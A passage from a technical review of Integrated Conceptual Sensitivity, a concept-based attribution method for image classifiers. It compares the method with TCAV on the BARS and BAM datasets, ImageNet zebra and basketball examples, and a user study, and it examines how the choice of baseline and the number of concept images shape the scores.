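The intervals come from refitting the CAVs on resampled pictures. Most of the TCAV intervals run from 0 to 1, because a slightly different set of pictures can flip the unused concept's score from one extreme to the other. In the second layer, the MCS for colour was 0 in nearly every refit, so colour scored the same in the network that ignores it as in the network trained to recognise it. The ICS intervals are all well above 0.

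The colour rows are the harder test because the colour CAV is perfect even though the orientation network makes no use of colour, and a score is likely to mislead in such a case. The colour network, by contrast, has largely discarded orientation, and a linear classifier can hardly detect it there. The area under the classifier's ROC curve falls from 59 per cent in the first layer to 51 in the third, where 50 per cent is chance. An orientation CAV from that network therefore means very little, and a careful analyst would probably reject it before scoring it.

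The MCS somewhat favors ICS over TCAV because it subtracts the highest score over all the second network's classes. If a network has ten classes and the TCAV scores for an unused concept scatter around 0.5, the highest of the ten will usually be above 0.5, which pushes the MCS below its ideal. The highest of ten ICS scores near zero is still near zero. ICS also has no target value, so a method that exaggerated every relevant concept would get a better MCS. The MCS can show that ICS separates used from unused concepts, but not that 0.45 is the right size for the contribution.

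### Objects pasted onto scenes

The second dataset, BAM, also comes from Yang and Kim and is closer to real photographs. Its images show objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, pasted onto scenes from ten scene classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. The combinations are balanced across the 90,000 training images, so the object does not help predict the scene. One network learns to name the object and another to name the scene.

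Schrouff and colleagues took ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B3 networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on BAM. The object networks reached 80 per cent accuracy on test images and the scene networks 91 per cent. Yang and Kim had shown that such networks do no better than guessing when the relevant part of the picture is removed, so it is again known which concepts the networks use.

The next table shows the MCS for one object and one scene in ResNet50, from an early block of layers to the output just before the softmax. Schrouff and colleagues tested three objects and three scenes in all.

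| Concept | Layer | TCAV (ideal 0.5) | ICS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | conv3 | 0.04 (−0.36 to 0.51) | 0.00 (−0.19 to 0.23) |
| Dog | conv4 | 0.37 (−0.02 to 0.91) | 0.07 (−0.07 to 0.21) |
| Dog | conv5 | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.65) |
| Dog | last | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.79) |
| Bedroom | conv3 | 0.55 (0.32 to 0.69) | 0.10 (−0.08 to 0.29) |
| Bedroom | conv4 | 0.42 (0.17 to 0.75) | 0.44 (0.17 to 0.68) |
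| Bedroom | conv5 | 0.85 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.72 (0.57 to 0.84) |
| Bedroom | last | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.90 (0.87 to 0.92) |

In the last layer, ICS clearly separates the two networks for all six concepts, with medians from 0.73 to 0.92 and narrow intervals. These values use a baseline that removes a large, fixed amount of the concept from the activation. With a black image as the baseline, the medians in the same layer are only 0.15 to 0.21, but still clearly above zero. The TCAV medians in the last layer are all at or near 0 or 1, as on BARS.

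The advantage of ICS on BAM is confined to the deeper layers. In conv3, five of the six ICS intervals include zero, and in conv4 the intervals for all three objects still do. Some TCAV values in these early layers are close to their ideal of 0.5, including the one for "bedroom" in conv3.

A score near zero in an early layer is poor evidence that the network ignores a concept there. Anything the network uses to recognise a bedroom has to pass through each block, so a faithful score should find a contribution in all of them. Objects scored low because classifiers in the shallow layers could not pick them out at all, which made the CAVs poor. But the same layers separated scenes very well, and the score for "bedroom" in conv3 is still indistinguishable from zero. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the CAV's direction is uncertain in these wide layers unless there are many more concept images.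 This uncertainty affects ICS more than TCAV because the ICS formula uses the CAV twice.

Both datasets also test an easy case, because the concept that should score high is always one of the network's own classes, such as "dog" in a network trained to output "dog". In the last layer, finding that concept is close to reading the network's output. People who use concept scores usually want to know about a feature of a class, such as a zebra's stripes, and perhaps one that the network relies on only a little. Neither dataset contains such a case.

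BARS and BAM also exclude correlated concepts by design. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes an argument by Goyal and colleagues that TCAV is misleading when concepts occur together. If most vertical bars are green, "green" can score high in a network that has learned only about lines. In photographs, stripes appear with horse-shaped bodies and basketballs with wooden floors. ICS uses the same kind of CAV as TCAV, and these tests don't show how correlated concepts affect its scores.

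The BAM figures are also averages over classes. The only direct evidence that ICS explains single predictions, in a test where the correct answer is known, comes from the scores for individual images in BARS.

### Zebras and basketball

Schrouff and colleagues could only check whether the scores looked sensible on ImageNet photographs. They scored five concepts on 100 pictures of zebras, using the last layer of EfficientNet-B3 and a white image as the baseline. The concept "zebra", which they included as a check, ranked first, followed by "striped" and "horse". Three other architectures (ResNet50, MobileNet-V2 and Inception) gave broadly consistent results, though the distribution of scores across layers differed.

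The two methods gave different results for "dotted" and "zigzagged". The TCAV scores for these concepts were 0.176 and 0.0002, which suggests that both count strongly against "zebra". Their ICS scores overlapped with those of the CAVs trained on shuffled labels, so ICS detected no contribution from either concept. Schrouff and colleagues take this as a hint that ICS is better at ruling out meaningless concepts. But both results could be right, since adding zigzags to a zebra might well lower the predicted probability of "zebra", while zigzags can't contribute to the prediction for a photograph that has none.

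Three photographs of zebras at different distances show how the scores vary between individual images. In the most distant one, the animal looks more like a horse than in the others. As the zebra fills more of the frame, the score for "striped" rises and the score for "horse" falls. In the close-up, "striped" scores higher than it does for the zebra class as a whole. This is the hoped-for result, but the caption describes the three pictures as "cherry picked", so they illustrate the method rather than test it.

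The class "basketball" was more delicate, because Kim and colleagues had raised the possibility of racial bias in it. TCAV gave the ball, hoop, floor and jersey all a score of 1, while ICS ranked them. Schrouff and colleagues also built one CAV from pictures of men and women and another from pictures of players with darker and lighter skin. The TCAV scores were high, at 0.85 for gender and 0.91 for race, but the ICS scores for both were indistinguishable from those of shuffled CAVs.

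Schrouff and colleagues also report that the network correctly classified a few hand-picked images of players from minority groups, but they state that none of this proves the model is unbiased. Their caution is justified, because the test failed to detect a contribution from race but was rather insensitive. The classifier behind the race CAV was right only 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 99 per cent for the ball and the other game concepts, and the BAM results show that ICS can shrink considerably when a CAV is uncertain. The pictures came from a web search, and the researchers judged skin tone by eye. A bias that affects a small group of photographs could also be hidden in a distribution over 100 of them.

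A more mundane explanation for the ball's high scores is that many of ImageNet's "basketball" pictures show only a ball, so a network can do well on the class by recognising balls. The ball also scored high in most of the individual photographs, which were hand-picked too, while the scores for the hoop, floor and jersey varied with how much of each was visible.

### Can people predict the model better with the scores?

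Schrouff and colleagues also tested whether the scores help people. They recruited 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners and showed them 40 images from the internet, many of them awkward cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey. For each image, participants said whether they would label it "zebra" and whether they expected an Inception network to do so. Predicting a model's output is a common test of how well people understand the model.

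All participants saw some training images and were told that the network recognises 92 per cent of ImageNet's zebras. The first group (27 people) got no explanation. The second group (28 people) saw the distribution of ICS scores over the class for six concepts: animal, striped, savannah, four-legged, horse shape and colour. The third group (23 people) saw the same distributions and the ICS scores for each image.

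| Share of the network's predictions guessed correctly | No explanation | Class scores | Class and image scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 images | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Images the network got right (19) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Images people disagreed about (10) | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Images the network got wrong (11) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Participants who saw scores for the individual image guessed about five more of the network's 40 predictions correctly than those who saw no explanation, a statistically significant gain. They also agreed with each other much more about what the network would do. Class-level scores alone did not help and may have done slight harm (p = 0.03, uncorrected for multiple tests). Schrouff and colleagues point out that questions about single, unusual images are a poor test of a summary of a whole class, which seems fair.

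The gain was smallest on the 11 images that the network got wrong, where an explanation would be most useful. Accuracy on these rose from 0.68 to 0.74, which was not significant, though with so few images a real improvement could easily go undetected. The MCS also counts only correct predictions, so neither the tests on artificial data nor the user study shows that ICS helps to explain mistakes.

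The main result has another difficulty. When a network gives "zebra" a probability near zero from the baseline to the image, every slope on that path is nearly flat, so every concept scores about zero. A participant could therefore learn to answer "not zebra" whenever all the scores were close to zero, while ignoring what the concepts were. For the picture of the zebra-donkey cross, for example, all the scores were zero and the network answered "not zebra".

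It is unclear how much of the gain came from this cue. If participants had relied on it fully, they would probably have done better on the network's mistakes, and some wondered whether they could trust null scores as a sign of a negative prediction. A group that saw the same scores without the concept names, or only the zebra probability, would have settled this, but the study had no such group. It also had no group that saw the image scores without the class scores. The study shows that the display helped people predict the network's output, but not that they understood which concepts the network used.

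### Is the list of concepts complete?

Participants also questioned whether the six concepts covered everything relevant, since their instructions had warned them that other concepts might play a part. If all six scores are near zero, the network may have found nothing that looks like a zebra, or it may have responded to something not on the list. Schrouff and colleagues think these doubts probably explain the small gain on the network's mistakes. A mistake may well have a cause the analyst did not think of, and ICS can only score concepts for which someone has collected pictures.

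This problem hardly arises in BARS, because the bars differ systematically only in colour and orientation. For a photograph, it is not obvious when the list of concepts is finished. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* mentions one method for assessing a whole list, ConceptSHAP, which measures how sufficient a set of concepts is for explaining a model's predictions. The survey calls this property completeness, but it is different from the completeness of integrated gradients.

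The formula for ICS suggests a simpler check for a single prediction. Together, the CAVs on the list span part of the activation space. If $P$ projects a vector onto that part, the share of the change in output that the listed directions account for is

$$\Delta h_{\text{listed}} = \big(P(a - a')\big) \cdot \bar g ,$$

and the remainder, $\Delta h - \Delta h_{\text{listed}}$, belongs to directions outside the list. Because the projection treats the CAVs as a group, overlaps are not counted twice and the order of the concepts makes no difference. In the two-number example, where the probability rises by 0.453, a list containing only the CAV $(1, 0)$ accounts for 0.302 and leaves 0.151. Adding the diagonal CAV reduces the remainder to zero, even though the two separate scores add up to 0.755.

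A large remainder would indicate that the list is missing something, but not what. A small remainder is less informative, because two unlisted concepts with opposite effects can cancel, and an unlisted concept that overlaps with a listed one will seem to be covered. If "horse" is on the list and "donkey" is not, much of any contribution from "donkey" will probably be counted under "horse". Schrouff and colleagues do not report remainders for their zebra or basketball concepts, so it is unknown how much of those predictions their lists explain. They suggest combining concept scores with pixel attributions, which do not require a list of concepts.

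### Evidence from other groups

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have replicated these tests or published a new test of ICS. The favourable evidence comes from the method's developers, most of whom worked at Google. One of them, Been Kim, is the first author of the original TCAV paper and a co-author of the papers that introduced BARS, BAM and the MCS. These ties are no reason to distrust the results, but nobody has yet tried ICS on data chosen by someone with no stake in the method.

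The criticism of TCAV has more independent support than the proposed remedy. In *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), Crabbé and van der Schaar compared TCAV scores with the share of examples in each class that people had labeled as showing the concept. They found that TCAV tended to report class-concept associations that do not exist. Label frequency is a looser standard than the one BARS uses, since a network can ignore a concept that is common in a class. Their own remedy replaces the CAV with a region of activation space and does not involve ICS.

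Later studies that could have included ICS mostly leave it out. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) compares several ways of ranking concepts on data where the true concepts are known, which would have been a good test of ICS, but the only CAV method it includes is TCAV. Wenkmann and Garreau name two adaptations of TCAV that explain single predictions, but not ICS. One of the two, *Visual-TCAV* (2024), also applies integrated gradients to a layer's activations and includes its own experiment with tagged images, but it calculates a different score. The study of socioeconomic outcomes that added integrated gradients to TCAV doesn't test ICS either.

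There is little applied work on concept-based methods in general. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* finds that researchers have not explored them extensively in medical imaging, and suggests this may be partly because the methods require sets of example images.

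## How much does the score depend on the baseline?

ICS measures a concept's contribution relative to a baseline, so the score can change with the baseline. Stripes may add a lot to the zebra probability compared with a blank picture, but little compared with a photograph of a tiger. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues that an explicit baseline can be an advantage, because readers then know what the attribution is measured against.

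The choice of baseline can more than triple the score. In the two-number example, where the image has the activation $(1, 1)$ and an output of 0.953, the concept with the CAV $(1, 0)$ scores 0.302 with one of the baselines that Schrouff and colleagues propose and 0.953 with another.

### Blank, noisy and average pictures

The simplest baseline is the activation that the network produces for a chosen picture. Schrouff and colleagues consider a black image, a white image, random noise, and the pixel-by-pixel average or median of the dataset. Most of the results in their main text use the white image. These pictures show nothing in particular to a human viewer, but the network still has to produce an output for them. On BARS, the network trained on the bar's orientation gave the following probabilities for "vertical":

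| Baseline | Probability of "vertical" |
|---|---|
| Black image | 62% |
| White image | 100% |
| Random noise | 60% on average (standard deviation 41) |
| Average of the images | 66% |
| Average of the activations | 1% to 6%, depending on the layer |
| Entropy-maximising activation | 50% |

The network classified the white image as vertical with complete confidence, although the image contains no bar. With that image as the baseline, there is almost no rise in output to explain for a picture of a vertical bar, even though the bar is the only evidence in the picture. For a picture of a horizontal bar, the output falls by nearly 100 percentage points. With a baseline whose output is 50 per cent, the output rises by about 50 points for the vertical bar and falls by about 50 points for the horizontal bar.

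Noise looks neutral only on average. The network classified individual noise images confidently, some as vertical and some as horizontal, so a single noise image gives a baseline near 0 or near 1. The layer's response to the average picture also differs from the average of its responses to individual pictures, so the two give different baselines. Schrouff and colleagues describe the output for the average picture as a tie, but their table gives 66 per cent. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes that a mean state may never occur in reality. Here, an average of horizontal and vertical bars in two colours resembles no picture in the dataset.

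Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, saw the same problem in an object detector, which produced bounding boxes and class scores for a completely black image. They still recommend a black baseline, partly because zero is the natural origin for pixel values and partly because it is almost impossible to find an input that produces a desired output.

The choice of baseline may matter less in a network with many classes. Schrouff and colleagues report that a black baseline and a white baseline gave consistent results for the ImageNet zebras. A network with 1,000 classes probably assigns almost no probability to "zebra" for a blank image of either colour, whereas a network with two classes has to divide all the probability between them.

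### A baseline with a neutral output

Instead of choosing a picture, the analyst can choose the output. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes. It is highest when every class has the same probability, which is 0.5 with two classes and 0.1 with ten. The entropy-maximising baseline is the activation closest to the image's own that has such an output. In general the analyst has to search for it, by minimising the distance from $a$ minus a large multiple of the entropy. (The published formula has a plus sign in place of the minus, which would lead to the most confident outputs instead.)

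In the last layer of a two-class network, no search is necessary. Let the output be $h(a) = \sigma(w \cdot a + c)$, where $w$ holds the weights of that layer and $c$ is its offset, and write $z$ for the image's logit, $w \cdot a + c$. The output is 0.5 wherever the logit is zero, and the nearest such point is

$$a' = a - z\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2} .$$

The displacement along the CAV is therefore $z\,(w \cdot v)/\lVert w \rVert^2$. On the path, the logit rises evenly from 0 to $z$, so the average slope of the sigmoid is $(\sigma(z) - 0.5)/z$, and the average slope along the CAV is $w \cdot v$ times that. When we multiply the two factors, $z$ cancels:

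$$\mathrm{ICS} = \frac{(w \cdot v)^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,\big(\sigma(z) - 0.5\big) = \cos^2(v, w)\,\big(h(a) - 0.5\big).$$

The concept's score is the output's distance from 0.5 multiplied by the squared cosine of the angle between the CAV and the weights. In the example, the weights are $(2, 1)$ and the baseline is $(-0.2, 0.4)$. The squared cosine for the CAV $(1, 0)$ is 0.8, so its score is 0.8 × 0.453 = 0.362. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, the score was 0.302. Both baselines have an output of exactly 0.5, so choosing a baseline with a neutral output doesn't determine the score. The scores differ because the image lies 1.2 units along the concept from $(-0.2, 0.4)$ but only 1 unit from $(0, 0)$.

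The formula also uses the image only through the output, so two images with the same output get the same score for every concept, whatever they show. This is a problem for a method that is supposed to explain single predictions. For example, a second image with the activation $(0.5, 2)$ also has a logit of 3. From $(0, 0)$, the concept $(1, 0)$ scores 0.151 and the concept $(0, 1)$ scores 0.302, which suits an image with little of the first and much of the second. The entropy-maximising baseline reverses the ranking and gives 0.362 and 0.091, the same scores as for the first image, because in this setting the relative scores depend on the weights of the last layer and not on the image.

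The squared cosine makes the score very sensitive to an imprecise CAV. If the cosine falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the score falls to a quarter of its previous value. Schrouff and colleagues warn that, for this reason, a poorly estimated CAV can produce a "dramatically small value".

On BARS, the black image and the entropy-maximising baseline both separate used from unused concepts, but the choice between them changes where in the network colour appears to matter most. From the first layer to the third, the Model Contrast Score for colour rises with the black image but falls from 0.47 to 0.34 with the entropy-maximising baseline.

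### Subtracting the concept

Schrouff and colleagues also build baselines from the CAV itself. The concept-forgetting baseline is $a' = a - \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. The whole path now runs along the CAV, so the displacement is $\lambda$, and completeness gives the score directly:

$$\mathrm{ICS} = \lambda \int_0^1 \nabla h_k\big(a - \lambda v + \alpha \lambda v\big) \cdot v \; d\alpha = h_k(a) - h_k(a - \lambda v).$$

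This is the output before the subtraction minus the output after it. The result holds in any layer and for any number of classes, and computing the score this way takes two passes through the later layers instead of a gradient at 50 points. The score can't exceed 1, because it is a difference between two probabilities. However, the CAV must have length 1. Schrouff and colleagues say they don't assume this here, but their proof uses the CAV as one of a set of perpendicular unit vectors.

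The table shows the example with each baseline:

| Baseline | Concept $(1, 0)$ | Concept $(0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0.302 | 0.151 |
| Entropy-maximising | 0.362 | 0.091 |
| Concept-forgetting, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.222 | 0.072 |
| Concept-forgetting, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.684 | 0.222 |
| Concept-forgetting, $\lambda = 100$ | 0.953 | 0.953 |

At $\lambda = 100$, subtracting either concept removes the entire output, so the weak concept scores as high as the strong one. The score then depends only on whether the output falls when the concept decreases, which is the kind of information a TCAV score contains. When $\lambda$ is very small, the score is roughly $\lambda$ times the conceptual sensitivity at the image, so saturation is a problem again. Schrouff and colleagues describe this trade-off and leave the choice of $\lambda$ to future work. A sensible upper limit would be the range that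 real photographs cover along the CAV.

A fixed $\lambda$ also undoes part of what ICS was designed for, because the displacement is the same for every image, including images without the concept. Suppose an image has the activation $(0, 1)$, with none of the first concept, and an output of 0.731. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the ICS of that concept is zero, as it should be. With concept-forgetting at $\lambda = 1$, it is 0.462, more than twice the score of the image that has the concept. Likewise, the brown horse gets credit for stripes because the network would respond to a change in stripes.

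The concept-occluding baseline avoids this by adapting the amount to the image. It moves the activation to the boundary of the concept classifier, where the classifier can't tell concept images from negative examples:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot v + b)\,v ,$$

where $b$ is the classifier's offset, rescaled along with the CAV. This is the concept-forgetting baseline with $\lambda = a \cdot v + b$, so the same closed form applies. If the boundary for the first concept lies at $a_1 = 0.5$, the image $(1, 1)$ scores 0.072 and the image $(0, 1)$ scores −0.150. The second score is negative because the baseline has more of the concept than the image does.

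Of these baselines, only the occluding one uses a zero point specific to the concept. A CAV is a direction with no origin, so the offset has to supply one. The choice is easier for methods that first break an activation into a weighted sum of concepts. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) both apply integrated gradients to the weights and start from zero, where the sum contains none of the concept. The boundary of a CAV classifier is a weaker condition than a zero weight, because an image on the boundary is ambiguous and may still contain some of the concept.

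### What happens on BAM

Differences of this size also occur in real networks. The next table gives the median Model Contrast Score in the last layer of ResNet50 for three of the baselines:

| Concept | Concept-forgetting ($\lambda = 100$) | Black image | Entropy-maximising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Bird | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Dog | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Bamboo forest | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
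| Bedroom | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Bowling alley | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Every score is positive, so all three baselines distinguish the network that uses the concept from the one that doesn't. But the score for "backpack" is 15 times as high with the first baseline as with the third. One block earlier, in conv5, that score is 0.61 with concept-forgetting and 0.08 with the black image. With the entropy-maximising baseline, all six medians in that block round to zero, so an analyst could conclude that the network doesn't use any of the concepts there.

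The order of the scores also changes with the baseline. "Bamboo forest" has the highest score with the first two baselines and the lowest with the third, where its 95 per cent interval (0.02 to 0.03) doesn't overlap with that of "bird" (0.04 to 0.07). The scores for objects and scenes come from different networks, so they don't rank concepts within one prediction, but the change is a reason not to assume that rankings stay the same under a different baseline.

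The 100 in the first column is hard to interpret. Schrouff and colleagues don't require these CAVs to have length 1, so the distance subtracted is 100 times a length they don't give. The subtraction was probably less extreme than in the two-number example. If it had wiped out the output no matter which concept was tested, the unused concepts would have scored about as high as the used ones, and the contrast between them would have disappeared.

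### Activations that match no photograph

An activation with part of the CAV subtracted may match no real photograph, like the points on the path from a black image. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of how this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of a class fill a disc. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the point at its right edge with the vertical coordinate of the point at its top gives a point 1.4 radii from the centre, outside the disc, although each coordinate is ordinary for the class. The researchers also found that three common ways of editing activations moved them away from their natural distribution, including one that shifts them along a single mean direction, much as concept-forgetting does.

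This is harmless if the later layers ignore the directions involved, but if the edited activation triggers computations that no real input would, the output may change for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, if subtracting "striped" moves a zebra photograph's activation so far that the network no longer detects any animal, ICS attributes the whole drop in the output to stripes. The completeness check can't detect this problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that a path starting outside the training data passes through a region where training never constrained the gradients, yet the attributions still add up to the correct total.

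The subtraction may not remove the concept. Projecting an activation onto the plane perpendicular to the CAV removes only what one linear classifier measures, and in a wide layer many different directions can encode the same concept. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, therefore claims too much when it describes this projection as eliminating the concept. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) sets a stricter standard, under which separate classifiers called validation probes should give every value of the concept the same probability after a perfect removal. The CAV's own classifier can't provide this check because the occluding baseline is constructed to make that classifier undecided.

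Even removing the stripes concept perfectly from one layer wouldn't show what the network would do if the animal had no stripes. Schrouff and colleagues say that their baselines don't estimate a concept's causal effect. As evidence, they reflected an image's activation across the concept boundary, so that it had as much of the opposite concept as it previously had of the concept. They found that an image could produce this reflected activation and still look identical to the original. The concept classifier's result flipped, but the model's prediction didn't change. A change along the CAV therefore doesn't have to correspond to any visible change in the concept.

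A causal test has to change the concept in the input. Goyal, Shalit and Kim proposed using a generative model to change the concept in a picture, then comparing the outputs for the original and changed pictures. Recolouring the bars in BARS was a simple test of this kind. For zebras, the test depends on the quality of the generated pictures, which may change more than the stripes.

### Choosing and reporting a baseline

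Recent work on integrated gradients often looks for a baseline that the network would encounter in practice. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains how a network detects tumours in microscope slides, uses slides without tumours as the source of its baseline for a tumour slide. It avoids the zero vector, which may have an unintended meaning in the network's internal space, and the dataset mean, which tends to favour the most common class. For language models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) integrates between a prompt and a corrupted version of it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the symbol for a hidden word because its model learned during training to treat this symbol as missing information, but ordinary image classifiers have no such symbol.

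*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) defines the ideal version of such a baseline as one that gives a neutral prediction and differs from the input only in the features that cause the prediction, so all of the attribution goes to those features. For a photograph of a zebra, this might be the same photograph with the stripes edited out. Its activation would at least come from a picture, although the points between the two activations might still not match any picture.

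Another approach is to average over many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) describes a version called Expected Gradients, which draws the baselines from a reference distribution, usually the dataset. Applying this to ICS would measure a concept's contribution relative to a typical photograph. Schrouff and colleagues suggest averaging as future work. The computation grows with the number of baselines, so 20 baselines with 50 points each require 1,000 gradients per image. The average can also be hard to interpret. For a vertical bar in BARS, the output rises by about 0.38 from the black image and by zero from the white one, so the average of 0.19 describes neither comparison.

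It is more informative to report the scores for several baselines separately, along with the output at each baseline, which shows how large a change in output the scores refer to. It is hard to predict how much the scores will differ. With plain integrated gradients on ImageNet pixels, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) found that a standard quality measure rose from 0.16 with a black image to 0.30 with a blurred copy of the input. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared twelve baselines and found mostly small effects that depended on the network. For text, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) found that four baselines performed about equally well. These results are averages over a dataset, which can stay the same while individual explanations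 change, and none of the tests involved CAVs.

An analyst might also use only the ranking of the scores. The best evidence on this approach comes from *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), which studied a network model of the fruit fly's visual system. The model has 604 classes of connection, few enough that Dhawan could intervene on each one and measure its true effect. Dhawan computed integrated gradients over the connection strengths, starting from zero. For one of the two behaviours tested, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.777 with the effects of setting connections to zero. The same scores had a correlation of only 0.122 with the effects of replacing each connection's signal with its average from other stimuli.

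Dhawan concludes that the sizes of the effects are meaningful only for the intervention that the attribution assumes. But a rank correlation compares orderings, so most of the ranking was lost too. The scores still roughly separated important connections from unimportant ones. A connection from the true top 20 outscored one from outside it more than 90 per cent of the time, although only about nine of the 20 appeared in the top 20 by score. If concept scores behave similarly, an analyst can have some confidence in concepts that score high with every baseline, but not in their exact order.

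## Why does the method need labelled concept images, and how do they distort it?

Integrated gradients works without concept labels, but to measure how much "striped" contributed to a prediction, an analyst needs to know which direction in the layer represents "striped". The analyst can only find that direction from pictures that somebody has chosen.

### Choosing the images

The analyst has to choose new images for every concept and fit a separate CAV in every layer she wants to study. Schrouff and colleagues took their striped, dotted and zigzagged textures from the original TCAV experiments. For the other concepts, they automatically downloaded images from Google searches and reviewed them by hand. They removed pictures that showed a second concept, such as a hoop above a wooden floor, and pictures with watermarks, drawings or captions, which left about 100 images per concept. The six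 concepts in their user study needed about 100 pictures on each side of the comparison, or roughly 1,200 in total, to explain a single class.

In specialised fields, the labelling may require experts. Nicolson and colleagues studied a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, using a dataset in which experts had labelled 12 clinical features. The researchers themselves labelled three more concepts that a layperson can recognise (dark corners, dark borders and rulers).

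The labels also depend on judgement. For the basketball experiment, Schrouff and colleagues assigned gender from the players' appearance and from the pictures' captions or web links, such as "Women League". The resulting CAV therefore represents gender as the researchers perceived it, and the same applies to the CAV for race. They did not have the players' consent, and they recommend that real applications use images of people who have consented and reported their own demographic information.

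The negative examples affect a CAV's meaning as much as the concept images do. Schrouff and colleagues contrasted stripes with random photographs in the zebra experiment, but with dotted patterns in the user study. Both CAVs are called "striped", but the second also points away from dots. When Nicolson and colleagues trained classifiers for the clinical features of skin lesions, accuracy was only 50 to 65 per cent with random images as negative examples. It rose to between 60 and 75 per cent with images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature.

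### Too few images for a wide layer

With 100 concept images and 100 negative examples, the classifier is trained on 200 points in a space of 100,352 dimensions. When there are more dimensions than points, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if the labels are random. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers for 148 object concepts on 50 positive and 50 negative images each, and every classifier separated its training images perfectly. Many different boundaries fit the same images equally well, so a new sample of images can give a CAV that points in a rather different direction.

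The effect on ICS follows from its formula. Let $v$ be the CAV that unlimited images would give and $\hat v$ the estimated CAV, at an angle $\theta$ to $v$. If the error is random and the baseline is fixed, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ICS}(\hat v)\big] = \cos^2\theta \;\mathrm{ICS}(v) + \sin^2\theta \;\frac{\Delta h - \mathrm{ICS}(v)}{d - 1},$$

where $\Delta h$ is the change in output and $d$ is the number of dimensions. In a wide layer the second term is negligible, so the score shrinks by the squared cosine of the angle. At 60 degrees, only a quarter of it remains. Conceptual sensitivity uses the CAV once instead of twice, so it shrinks only by the cosine. Its sign survives as long as the random part of the slope stays smaller than the real part, so a TCAV score can look normal when the ICS has almost vanished.

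Schrouff and colleagues confirmed the shrinkage on BARS. When they reduced the ratio of training images to dimensions from 30 to 0.1, the Model Contrast Score fell from about 45 per cent to 15 per cent. If the CAV was nearly exact at a ratio of 30, a fall to a third corresponds to an error of about 55 degrees in its direction. The ratio is far lower for ordinary image classifiers. With 200 images and 100,352 dimensions it is 0.002, and reaching 30 would require about three million images. When Schrouff and colleagues applied ICS to larger networks with few concept images, some scores were below 0.1 per cent.

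Schrouff and colleagues added flipped copies of their images and copies with altered contrast, brightness, hue and saturation. With the concept-forgetting baseline, this raised the contrast scores on BAM in most layers, especially the deeper ones, but it helped only marginally with a black image as the baseline. The copies can train the classifier to ignore changes in brightness, but they add no new scenes or objects. Schrouff and colleagues also tested several forms of regularisation, which restrict the classifier's weights. None increased the scores, although their paper later suggests regularisation and smaller layers as possible remedies.

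### A test in which 30 images were enough

*Visual-TCAV*, a related method that also applies integrated gradients to a layer's activations, reports more encouraging results with few concept images. The researchers tested the final layer of ResNet50V2 with two concepts, "striped" (120 images) and "steeple" (75 images). They repeatedly drew smaller random sets from these images, recalculated the CAV, and compared the resulting attribution, averaged over the same 50 test images, with the attribution from the full set. With 30 concept images, the mean absolute error was below 0.01 for both concepts, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Even five images gave a rough estimate.

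This doesn't contradict the result on BARS, mainly because the CAVs are different. In *Visual-TCAV*, a CAV is the average activation of the concept images minus that of the negative examples, averaged again over all positions in the image. This pooled-CAV has one weight per feature map, so it has 2,048 weights in this layer instead of about 100,000. With 30 concept images and the method's usual 500 random photographs, the ratio of images to dimensions is about 0.26, more than a hundred times the ratio for an unpooled CAV with 200 images. Averaging also gives only one possible CAV for a set of images, while a classifier could often separate the same images with many different boundaries.

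The two tests also measure different things. On BARS, the researchers knew which concept each network used, so a falling contrast score meant the method was losing a real effect. The stability test compares a small set of images with the larger set it was drawn from. If all 75 pictures of steeples showed a blue sky, the CAV from 30 of them would also reflect the sky, and the error would still be small. The test also averages over 50 images, which can hide errors in single predictions, and it covers only two concepts in one layer of one network. The attribution in *Visual-TCAV* has a different formula, so the result does not show how a pooled-CAV would affect ICS.

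A second experiment in *Visual-TCAV* simulated careless image collection by adding random photographs to the concept set. Even adding 30 random photographs to 30 real examples raised the attribution only slightly. This kind of CAV is the difference between the average of the concept images and the average of the random images. If half of the concept images are random photographs, their average moves halfway towards the random average, so the difference is half as long but points in the same direction. Random labelling mistakes are therefore fairly harmless. A mistake that all the concept images share changes the direction, and adding more images of the same kind does not correct it.

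### When the CAV contains another concept

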